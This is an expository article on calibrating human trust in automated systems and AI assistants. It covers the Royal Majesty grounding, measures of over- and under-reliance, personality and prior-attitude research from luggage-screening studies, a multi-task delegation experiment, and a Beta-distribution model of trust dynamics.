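# Calibrating Human Trust in Autonomous Agents: How People Differ and How Agents Can Adapt

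## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches what the system can do. Research on it began with autopilots, industrial controllers and alarms, and now includes robots and assistants built on language models. Researchers often call all of these *agents*, meaning anything that acts on a person's behalf. People who work with the same agent, and see the same successes and failures, come to trust it to different degrees. Some accept bad advice from it, others reject good advice, and the same person can do both within an hour.

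### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for a second, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the wrong positions. The crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. The accident injured nobody and cost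 about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

The officers had several ways to discover the GPS error. A second radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used GPS figures, so the chart matched the faulty receiver. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but both now used the same speed and heading data, so they matched too. Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action. He also told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

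The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated features as part of the probable cause, along with inadequate training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. It also thought the officers may have come to believe a second source was unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable GPS. That record was evidence for trusting the GPS, and on almost any other voyage that trust would have served them well.

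### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually performs the task. Reliance is what the person does: accepting the agent's output, checking it, overriding it or handing over the job. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS stopped being trustworthy 52 minutes into the voyage, but the officers trusted it and relied on it as much as before. The paper also cites this case, though it says the ship drifted for 24 hours.

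How much people trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also matter. Conversely, someone may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Relying on a weaker performer is not always a mistake. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the case of a person who hands a task to an AI that does it worse than they would,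 because this frees their attention for something more important.

The standard names for the two kinds of bad reliance come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of automation. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a job without regard to the effect on the people doing it. They wrote that monitoring depends partly on how reliable the automation is and how noticeable its status indicators are. Both factors made monitoring harder on the Royal Majesty, where the receiver almost never failed and only two small groups of letters showed that it had.

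Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley explain that even a good detector can produce many of them when its designers set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 case out of 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of healthy cases. Over 1,000 cases it will sound about 51 times, and about one of those alarms will be real. An operator who stops responding after so many false alarms is being reasonable, but will miss the real fault when it occurs.

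### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse describe behaviour, and Lee and See added terms for the trust behind it. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the agent's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. For example, an agent might be right 95% of the time on easy cases and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A user who expects 80% on the easy cases and 70% on the hard ones has the average right, at 75%, but will rely on the agent too much on hard cases and too little on easy ones. This user's trust has poor resolution because it differs by only 10 points between the two kinds of case, while the agent's capability differs by 40.

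Specificity describes how narrowly trust attaches to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function and mode of a system to a different degree. With high temporal specificity, their trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment instead of reflecting only its long-run performance. The officers of the Royal Majesty lacked both. They treated "the GPS" as one thing when it had a satellite mode and a dead-reckoning mode of very different accuracy, and they relied on an opinion formed over years during an afternoon when it no longer held. Fully calibrated trust therefore has to match the agent's capability both on average and in each situation, and the second is much harder to achieve.

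### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

When an agent gives advice that is either right or wrong, researchers can turn misuse and disuse into two rates:

Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The traditional count of over-reliance includes cases where the advice changed nothing. For example, a person may reach a wrong answer alone, receive the same wrong answer from the agent, and keep it. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only cases where the person and the agent initially disagreed, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the resulting measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with right advice in which the person switched to it. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person kept a right answer. If there are only two possible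 answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, so RAIR is 1 minus the under-reliance rate above and RSR is 1 minus the over-reliance rate.

For example, two users might each face 100 such disagreements, in which the agent is right 70 times and the user 30 times. The first user switches to the agent's answer in 60 of the 70 cases where the agent is right and in 6 of the 30 where it is wrong. This gives 60 correct answers from switching and 24 from keeping their own answer, or 84 in all. The second user also switches 66 times, but at random. On average, this user switches in 66% of the 70 cases where the agent is right, which gives 46.2 correct answers, and keeps their own answer in 34% of the 30 cases where the agent is wrong, which gives 10.2 more, for a total of about 56.

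| User | Switches to right advice (of 70) | Switches to wrong advice (of 30) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 | 6 | 14% | 20% | 84 |
| Random, same number of switches | 46.2 | 19.8 | 34% | 66% | 56.4 |
| Always switches | 70 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 70 |

The first two users both follow the agent 66% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at the amount of reliance would call both well calibrated. The user in the third row, who always switches, has the worst possible over-reliance rate but still beats the random user by almost 14 answers. Matching the amount of reliance to the agent's accuracy is therefore a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad.

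*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction by separating two kinds of loss, one from following advice too often or too rarely and the other from failing to distinguish right advice from wrong. It measures both against what a rational decision-maker would achieve on the same task. If our two users had enough information to identify every piece of wrong advice, a perfect user would switch 70 times and score 100. Anyone who switches only 66 times can score at most 96. Each user therefore loses 4 correct answers through the wrong amount of reliance. The selective user loses another 12 through poor discrimination, and the random user loses almost 40.

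Real experiments show the same split. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and sorted every trial into one of four outcomes. Between the first condition and the fourth, the share of trials in which people followed correct advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0%. The share in which they followed wrong advice also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1%, and the share in which they overrode wrong advice fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. The four outcomes imply that the advice was right in 75% of trials in both conditions. Under-reliance, the share of correct advice that people rejected, therefore fell from about 32% to 23%, while over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that they followed, rose from about 56% to 64%. The richer presentation made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when it was right. Even in the better condition, they made the appropriate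 choice in about 67% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

To count disagreements, researchers need each person's own answer before the advice appears, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. But committing to an answer first is known to make people think harder about advice, so the procedure may well improve the behaviour it is meant to measure. Where no first answer exists, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance using a control group that works without AI. The share of this group who disagree with the AI's recommendation is an estimate of how many people could have changed their minds, and the increase in agreement among those who receive the advice is an estimate of how many did. This works for groups but cannot identify which individuals over-relied. For numerical estimates, researchers often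 use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far they could have moved. Someone who guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that measures of this kind describe how much people rely on advice, and that it is harder to determine whether they should have relied on it.

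The National Academies cite experiments in which better-calibrated trust did not produce better results. One reason is that a person and an agent may make the same mistakes. If both fail on the same cases, they have few disagreements worth resolving, so even a person who knows exactly when to trust the agent gains little.

### Three ways of measuring trust

The rates above measure reliance, but trust is an attitude that researchers have to infer. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods for doing so into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Physiological measures such as heart rate, gaze and brain recordings usually need special hardware, so most experiments use a questionnaire, a quick rating after each trial, or the person's behaviour.

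A questionnaire asks people how far they agree with a series of statements about the agent, often at the end of a session. The statements can cover several grounds for trust, such as ability and reliability, and researchers can check whether the answers are consistent with each other. However, people have to answer from memory and sum up a whole session in one judgement. Many questionnaires also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about what the person intends to do, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. Researchers often alter a validated scale to suit their own system, and the earlier validation may then no longer apply. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) discusses this problem.

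Ratings after each trial, usually answers to a single question on a numerical scale, show how trust changes when the agent succeeds or fails, but a single question cannot show why. Asking it also interrupts the work, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes self-report as too intrusive for applied settings. For example, stopping a drive every two minutes to ask about trust is practical in a simulator but not in a real car.

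Measuring behaviour avoids interrupting people, and behaviour is what determines whether a ship runs aground. But the same act can come from different attitudes. One person may accept a recommendation because they think the agent is excellent, and another because they have ten seconds left and no better idea, yet their acceptances look identical in the log. This method also provides no data when people have no opportunity to accept or refuse.

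Some studies find a strong relation between what people report and what they do, but others find very little. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes two of the latter. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Schmitt and colleagues studied people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot and found a gap between reported trust and behaviour, which they called the "trust reliance paradox". A design that raises trust ratings may therefore leave reliance unchanged, or make it worse.

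### Traits and states

The meaning of a trust measurement also depends on when the researcher takes it, because people bring some trust to an agent before they have seen it do anything and revise that trust as they gain experience with it. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and divided trust into three layers, much as psychologists distinguish stable traits from changeable states. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al., who applied the model to automated vehicles, connect it with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on current circumstances, such as risk and workload. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, both from hearing about it beforehand and from watching it work.

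The case of the second officer of the Royal Majesty shows how one layer of trust can exist without another. He had joined the company on May 1, 1995, had never before served on a ship of this kind, and had stood watches alone for about three weeks. Whatever trust he had in the GPS cannot have come from three and a half years of watching it himself. Much of it must have come from his colleagues' habits and the system's reputation, or from a general readiness to believe instruments.

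Propensity to trust is only partly stable over time. Lee and See report that scores on Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about trust in other people, had a correlation of 0.56 between two sittings seven months apart, so one set of scores accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other. Some of the difference is noise in the questionnaire, but the trait is still much less fixed than, for example, adult height. It matters most at the start, when the person has little other information, and matters less as they gain experience. People who trust readily are not necessarily gullible. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored higher on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%.

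A person's state of trust needs to be measured repeatedly. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust at several points during an automated drive and treated calibration as the outcome of a process. People differ in how their trust changes as well as in where it starts. In several studies that Lee and See describe, some participants' trust changed considerably with the automation's capability while others' hardly changed, which is a reason to fit a model of trust to each person separately. The National Academies add that when highly reliable automation fails, trust tends to split into two clusters, and that predisposition to trust does not explain the split well. The average for such a group describes almost nobody in it. A single questionnaire at the end also hides differences, because a person whose trust has risen to 60 out of 100 gets the same score as one whose trust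 has fallen to 60.

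## Personality and prior attitudes: from luggage screening to language-model assistants

To learn whether personality affects trust, researchers have to keep the agent's performance the same for everyone. Otherwise, differences in trust may only reflect differences in what people saw the agent do. Luggage screening makes this easy because the experimenter can decide beforehand which bags hold a weapon and which ones the automated detector will get wrong, then show the same X-ray images to hundreds of people.

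### Trust before and after using a weapons detector

Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, asked 253 undergraduates to find guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with an automatic screener that they could use or ignore. (Drzakowski has since published as Stephanie Merritt.) The thesis distinguishes two decisions that people can get wrong, whether to use the machine and whether to watch it for errors while it runs. Trust in the screener and liking for it predicted both decisions. Extraversion, conscientiousness, confidence in one's own ability and the wish to save mental effort predicted neither. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18, so large effects of personality are unlikely, but small ones are possible.

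Merritt and Daniel Ilgen followed this with a better-known luggage experiment, *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), in which 255 students rated their trust in an automated aid and chose when to use it. They varied how the aid behaved and asked the students how they perceived it. Students who used the same aid perceived it differently, and these differences were related to their personal traits. Perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the aid's actual behaviour explained. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same students rated both the aid and their trust in it, and someone who simply liked the aid would have given high ratings on both.

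The students answered the same six trust questions before using the aid, when they had only their general attitude to machines to go on, and again afterwards, when they also knew what this machine had done. Merritt and Ilgen found that the two sets of answers related differently to other variables, and concluded that the questions had measured dispositional trust the first time and history-based trust the second. They also found that propensity to trust machines and extraversion improved predictions of who would use the aid. The role of extraversion is doubtful, however, because the thesis had found no effect of it with the same kind of task and a sample of almost the same size.

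Later work supports the link between propensity and early trust. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026) found that participants' propensity to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted an automated aid at the start. The study also succeeded in putting participants into particular emotional states, but these had no significant relation to trust in the aid or reliance on it.

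The effect of propensity is less clear once people have experience. In *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, people searched a display with and without an automated helper, and their trust fell over the session. Those with a higher propensity to trust machines had higher trust on average, but their trust fell about as much as everyone else's.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) suggests the opposite. In this experiment, 225 people searched 200 luggage images with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more, both up and down, when the reliability changed. The difference disappeared when the experimenters changed what people believed caused the errors. This fits the 1993 result above, in which people who scored high on complacency caught more of the automation's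 failures.

The wording of the usual questionnaire may explain part of this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as a six-item scale with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." A person who agrees with that statement is reporting both that they trust machines at first and that they stop when they have a reason to. High scorers should therefore trust an aid at first and lose that trust quickly if it performs badly, a pattern that a researcher could easily miss by averaging over a whole session.

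### Attitudes that people cannot report

Questionnaires depend on people knowing their own attitudes, so *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) also measured attitudes indirectly. Participants filled in a propensity questionnaire and then took an Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when automation shares a response key with pleasant words than when it shares one with unpleasant words is assumed to have a favourable implicit attitude, whatever they say when asked. Participants then screened luggage with an aid that performed well, poorly or somewhere in between, depending on how many errors it made and how obvious they were.

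The implicit and explicit measures did not correlate significantly, so the questionnaire could not have replaced the implicit test. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, each measure separately predicted trust, because unclear evidence needs interpreting and a person's automatic feeling about machines influences the interpretation. For example, if the aid marks a bag as dangerous and the image shows only a vague dark shape, a user with a favourable attitude may assume that the aid detected something, while a user with a less favourable attitude may count a false alarm. When errors were obvious, the two measures interacted, and people who scored high on both kept more trust.

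Merritt and colleagues concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust an aid, and that designers might use implicit attitudes to help calibrate trust. There is some evidence that implicit and explicit attitudes also diverge outside luggage screening. In *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022) tested 829 people and found mostly positive explicit attitudes to AI but negative implicit ones. However, reaction-time tests of this kind give fairly noisy scores for individuals, so they are better for showing that a group has an attitude than for helping an agent identify which users have it.

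### The perfect automation schema

A different prior belief might explain why some people abandon an aid after a single mistake. Researchers had proposed that many users hold a perfect automation schema, a mental template in which machines, unlike people, do not make errors. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works or does not. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust.

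The two parts of the schema, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, were only weakly related. Only all-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after the aid made errors. Huber and colleagues therefore suggested treating them as separate constructs, with all-or-none thinking the better measure of the schema.

Suppose an aid has been right 19 times and then makes an error. A person who thinks in degrees might lower their estimate of its accuracy from nearly 100% to 95%, and would be right to keep using it. An all-or-none thinker concludes that the aid does not work and largely discounts the 19 successes. High expectations alone do not have this effect, because a person can expect a great deal from a machine and still treat the error as one failure in twenty.

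Later researchers found that the questionnaire's items were not very consistent with each other and wrote an updated version. The original idea that people hold machines to a higher standard also looks doubtful. When experimenters presented support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice, people trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. They forgave all three about equally after failures. All-or-none thinking may therefore be a general way of judging performance that some people also apply to machines.

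### One assistant, three tasks

A luggage-screening system does one job, but people use the same language-model assistant for grammar, travel and factual questions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how trust in such an assistant develops. They recruited 240 US adults online (mean age 42) and measured their propensity to trust automation, AI literacy and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

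Each participant did three tasks of ten trials each, in one of six orders. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The AI assistant was simulated, and its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Before seeing the AI's answer on each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had not delegated, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. This feedback made learning easier than it usually is outside the laboratory, where someone who never delegates to an agent seldom finds out how it would have done.

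At the start of a task, people expected accuracy to be 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point they scored on the five-point propensity-to-trust scale. A person scoring 4 would therefore begin about 17 points above a person scoring 2. The analysis combines the opening beliefs from all three tasks, and two-thirds of those beliefs came from people who had already watched the same assistant do a different task, although Biswas and colleagues describe them as formed before any feedback.

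The researchers next compared each change in belief with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would recommend. The right amount of change depends on how firmly someone holds the original belief. To find out, they asked people at the start what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. Someone who expects 70% accuracy, and would move to 73% after a success or 63% after a failure, is reasoning as if they had already seen 9 trials, 6.3 of them successful. One more success makes 7.3 out of 10, and one more failure makes 6.3 out of 10. In general:

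Change in belief after trial *t* = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and *n* is the number of imaginary earlier trials, 9 in this example.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only 52% of the recommended amount. If the person in the example did the grammar task and saw the AI get 3 of 10 answers right, a full update would lower their estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 49%. An update about half that size would lower it only to about 59%, almost double the true accuracy. So even an ideal learner would still have overtrusted the assistant after ten trials.

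The 52% is probably somewhat too low. People gave their hypothetical answers on sliders, and random error in those answers makes beliefs look less responsive than they are. The main analysis also used only 3,430 belief changes from the 7,200 trials, because many of the hypothetical answers failed the quality checks. Looser checks gave figures between 47% and 49%, so the choice of data made little difference.

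### Trust that spills over from one task to the next

Participants' beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. In a second statistical model, the carry-over was more than 4 points. Their trust had low functional specificity, because experience of one function affected what they expected from another.

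Part of this carry-over could be personality. A person who trusts automation readily will tend to report high beliefs in both tasks, even if the first teaches them nothing about the second. Biswas and colleagues ruled out AI literacy and need for cognition as explanations, but they do not report the same check for propensity to trust, which had the largest effect on opening beliefs. Other evidence from the experiment suggests that experience also carried over. The assistant's actual accuracy in the earlier task, which depended on the random order, predicted the next opening belief, but it added nothing once the statistical model included what people had come to believe. The assistant's performance therefore affected expectations for the next task through the impression it made.

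The researchers' rational standard, a complete reset of trust between tasks, seems too strict. If an assistant plans trips well, a new user has good reason to think it was competently built and may handle pictures well too. That inference failed here because the experimenters set the assistant's accuracy on each of the three tasks separately. It often fails with real assistants too, since their abilities can be very uneven, but the sensible response is to give the earlier task less weight rather than ignore it. The experiment also can't show whether failing at grammar damages trust more than failing at picture questions, because the assistant was always worst at grammar and best at pictures.

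### How belief and self-confidence combine

People delegated more when they expected the AI to be right, and less when they felt able to do the task themselves. In a model that included both factors, a person who delegates half the time would delegate about 59% of the time if they expected the AI to be 20 points more accurate, and about 42% if their self-confidence were 20 points higher instead. Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI's accuracy the dominant influence, but the difference between the two effects is about as large as the uncertainty in either one. A safer conclusion is that people compared the AI's ability with their own and gave both considerable weight.

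This comparison can lead people to under-rely on an agent they judge correctly. Someone who knows that the assistant gets 90% of picture questions right will still do the task themselves if they think their own accuracy is 95%. If their accuracy is actually 70%, giving them better information about the assistant would not help, because they are wrong about their own ability.

In the grammar task, participants would have done better to guess than to delegate. They had to say whether each sentence was correct, so guessing would have been right half the time, while the AI was right on 30% of questions. Participants delegated less often in this task than in the others, and belief in the AI had its strongest effect here. Most people delegated picture questions anyway, which left less room for belief to matter.

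The three traits had different relations to belief and to delegation:

| Trait | Change in expected accuracy per scale point | Relation to delegation, with belief held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | +7.3 points | More delegation |
| AI literacy | +2.3 points | No reliable effect |
| Need for cognition | −2.0 points (*p* = 0.058) | No reliable effect |

The propensity figure is slightly lower than the 8.4 above because this model includes all three traits together. AI literacy was associated with greater optimism about the assistant, so training in AI may not make users more cautious.

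### Age, gender, culture and expertise

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which should help detect traits' effects that are too small for a single experiment to find. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and their shared situation all significantly predicted trust. Significance means only that an effect is unlikely to be zero, and with 65 articles even a small effect can be significant.

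An earlier meta-analysis of trust between humans and robots, by Hancock and colleagues (2011), found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors that researchers had measured, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in trust. In experiments, the average difference between groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But these averages cover every kind of influence, and the robot's performance and attributes contributed most, so the effect of the user's personality alone is likely to be smaller.

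Another disadvantage of broad personality traits is that they cover much more than trust. Psychologists usually describe personality with five dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Propensity to trust other people is only one part of agreeableness, alongside others such as altruism and tender-mindedness. A high agreeableness score may come mostly from these other parts and be a poor guide to whether the person will accept a machine's result for a suitcase. A questionnaire about trusting machines measures something much closer to that behaviour.

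In studies of age and trust, the type of technology matters as well as the person. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, compared young adults, military personnel and older adults across several uses of automation and found that trust differed greatly between the groups and between the uses. The group differences are hard to attribute to any one characteristic, because soldiers and students differ in training, employment and much else besides age. Pak also warns that results from specialist systems may not carry over to consumer products, and much of what researchers know about personality and trust comes from studies in which undergraduates examined X-ray images.

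Hoff and Bashir's review, which divides trust into three layers, found no consistent gender difference in trust in automation. It also cites a comparison by Huerta and colleagues in which Mexican participants were more inclined than Americans to trust an automated decision aid. That comparison covers only two nationalities and one type of aid, so an agent cannot use it to infer anything about a particular user from where they come from.

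Expertise affects how much a person can gain from relying on an agent. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) found that an automated aid helped novices more than it helped professional screeners. Because a professional may lose little by ignoring the aid, a rate of reliance low enough to hurt a novice's performance can be reasonable for an expert.

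### Why traits predict trust better than reliance

Propensity to trust regularly predicts what people say about an agent, at least at first, but it predicts what they do much less regularly. It predicted use of the aid in Merritt and Ilgen's experiment and delegation in the 2026 experiment, but other traits and attitudes have failed to predict reliance. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants screened luggage with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Whether they trusted or liked one adviser more than the other did not predict whose advice they followed later in the task.

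Some of this gap arises because a trait affects belief, which in turn affects behaviour, and the effect shrinks at each step. In the 2026 experiment, one extra point of propensity raised expected accuracy by 8.4 points, and a rise of that size would take a person who delegates half the time to about 54%. The effect is real, but a small study would almost certainly miss it. Suppose a trait correlates 0.3 with trust, trust correlates 0.3 with reliance, and the trait affects reliance only through trust. The trait will then correlate only 0.09 with reliance. A researcher needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and nearly 1,000 for a correlation of 0.09. A study of 50 or 100 people that finds an effect on trust but none on reliance is therefore consistent with what we would expect if the trait affects reliance only through trust.

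Unreliable measures shrink the observed effect further. If a trait questionnaire has a test-retest reliability of only 0.56, the figure Lee and See report for Rotter's scale, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.22, even if the researcher measures behaviour perfectly. The observed effect also shrinks when most people behave alike, because there is little variation for any trait to explain. In Merritt and colleagues' two-adviser experiment, for example, participants often disregarded both sources of advice.

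The choice of analysis can also hide an effect. Researchers often test whether a trait predicts reliance while controlling for trust or belief. If the trait affects reliance by changing belief, this control removes the effect they are looking for. The AI literacy results in the table above have this problem. Literacy raised expectations, and higher expectations raised delegation, but literacy had no reliable effect once the model held belief constant. This means only that the analysis detected no effect of literacy on delegation beyond the one through expectations.

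Experience explains another part of the gap between initial trust and later reliance. If a person's original belief counts as much as 9 trials and they update fully, that belief carries 47% of the weight after ten real outcomes and about 4% after 200. Two people who start 17 points apart would be 8 points apart after ten trials and less than 1 point apart after 200. Real users learn more slowly, so their differences should last longer, and in the visual-search experiment they had not disappeared by the end of the session. A questionnaire that predicts first impressions well may still predict little about someone's hundredth decision. Experience alone will therefore tend to produce a gap in studies that measure trust at the start and reliance near the end.

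The kind of decision also matters. Participants in the 2026 experiment had to decide whether to delegate before they saw the AI's answer, so they had to rely mostly on their general opinion of the AI and of themselves. A luggage screener, by contrast, can look at the image and sometimes see the knife. The more a person can judge the individual case, the less their general attitude should affect what they do, which is good for calibration.

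Even a trait that predicted reliance well would not identify the people who rely on an assistant too much or too little. Suppose one user expects 75% accuracy from an assistant whatever the task, and a less trusting user expects 58%. Given the accuracies from the 2026 experiment, both would overtrust the assistant on grammar, the first by 45 points and the second by 28. The second would be almost exactly right on travel. Both would expect too little on picture questions, the first by 15 points and the second by 32. To decide which user to caution and which to encourage, an agent would need its own accuracy on the task as well as the users' propensity scores. It would also need information about how each user responds to successes and failures, which Chung and Yang (2024) have tried to predict from personal characteristics.

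## Three patterns of trust in an automated threat detector

A propensity score poorly predicts how someone will react to an agent's next mistake. To predict that, researchers need a trust rating after every trial and a formula that links each rating to the one before it. Guo and Yang (2020) proposed such a formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, so that a robot could estimate a user's trust mostly from its own record and seldom have to ask.

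### A running tally of good and bad experience

The model describes a person's trust with two numbers. One, α, is a tally of good experience with the agent, and the other, β, is a tally of bad experience. Trust is the good share of the total:

Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success by the agent adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The starting values, α₀ and β₀, represent the person's trust before the first trial. The model represents each person with only these four numbers (α₀, β₀, wˢ and wᶠ).

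For example, suppose someone starts with α₀ = 6 and β₀ = 4, and a failure weighs twice as much with them as a success (wˢ = 1, wᶠ = 2):

| What the person has seen | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| One failure | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 70 successes and 30 failures | 76 | 64 | 0.543 |
| The same, then one more failure | 76 | 66 | 0.535 |

A failure on the first trial lowers this person's trust by 10 points, but after 100 trials another failure lowers it by less than 1 point because the tally is so large by then. Guo and Yang chose this form to match three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) also found in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that failures had the larger effect.

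If wˢ and wᶠ are both 1, this is the same Bayesian rule that served as the standard in the three-task experiment above, with α₀ + β₀ as the number of imaginary earlier trials. Unequal weights change where trust ends up. With an agent whose reliability is *r*, it settles at:

Long-run trust = *r*wˢ ÷ (*r*wˢ + (1 − *r*)wᶠ)

The example person's trust would settle at about 0.54 if the agent is right 70% of the time, and at about 0.82 if it is right 90% of the time. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, these figures are too low by 16 and 8 points, and more experience will not correct them. Someone can therefore learn from every trial and still trust the agent too little, especially when it is less reliable.

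The tally ignores the order of events. Seventy successes and thirty failures produce the same final trust whether the failures come early, late or scattered. Yang and colleagues found that people's trust adjustments also show a contrast effect, meaning that people judge an event partly by comparison with what came before it. The model has no term for this effect. The model also gives a missed threat and a false alarm the same weight, although they may affect people differently.

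The model is named after the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve's average is α ÷ (α + β), and its width shows how far a person's ratings should scatter around that average. In the example, the standard deviation is about 15 points at the start and about 4 after 100 trials. The model will therefore be a bad fit for someone whose ratings still jump by 20 points at trial 90.

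### Fitting the model to one person

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' images for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. A detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable indicated whether it had found a threat. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials.

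The fitting starts with earlier users. For each of them, the researchers find the values of α₀, β₀, wˢ and wᶠ that make that person's ratings most likely. The spread of these values across all the earlier users becomes the prior, a first estimate of what the next user will be like. The new user then rates their trust after each of the first ten trials, and the program looks for the four values that maximize

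Σ log Beta(rating; α, β) + log P(α₀, β₀, wˢ, wᶠ)

The sum measures how well the values fit this person's ratings, and the last term measures how common such values were among earlier users. After the tenth trial, the person gives a rating only occasionally, for example every ten trials, and the program refits the four values after each rating. Between ratings, it updates its estimate of the person's trust using only the detector's successes and failures.

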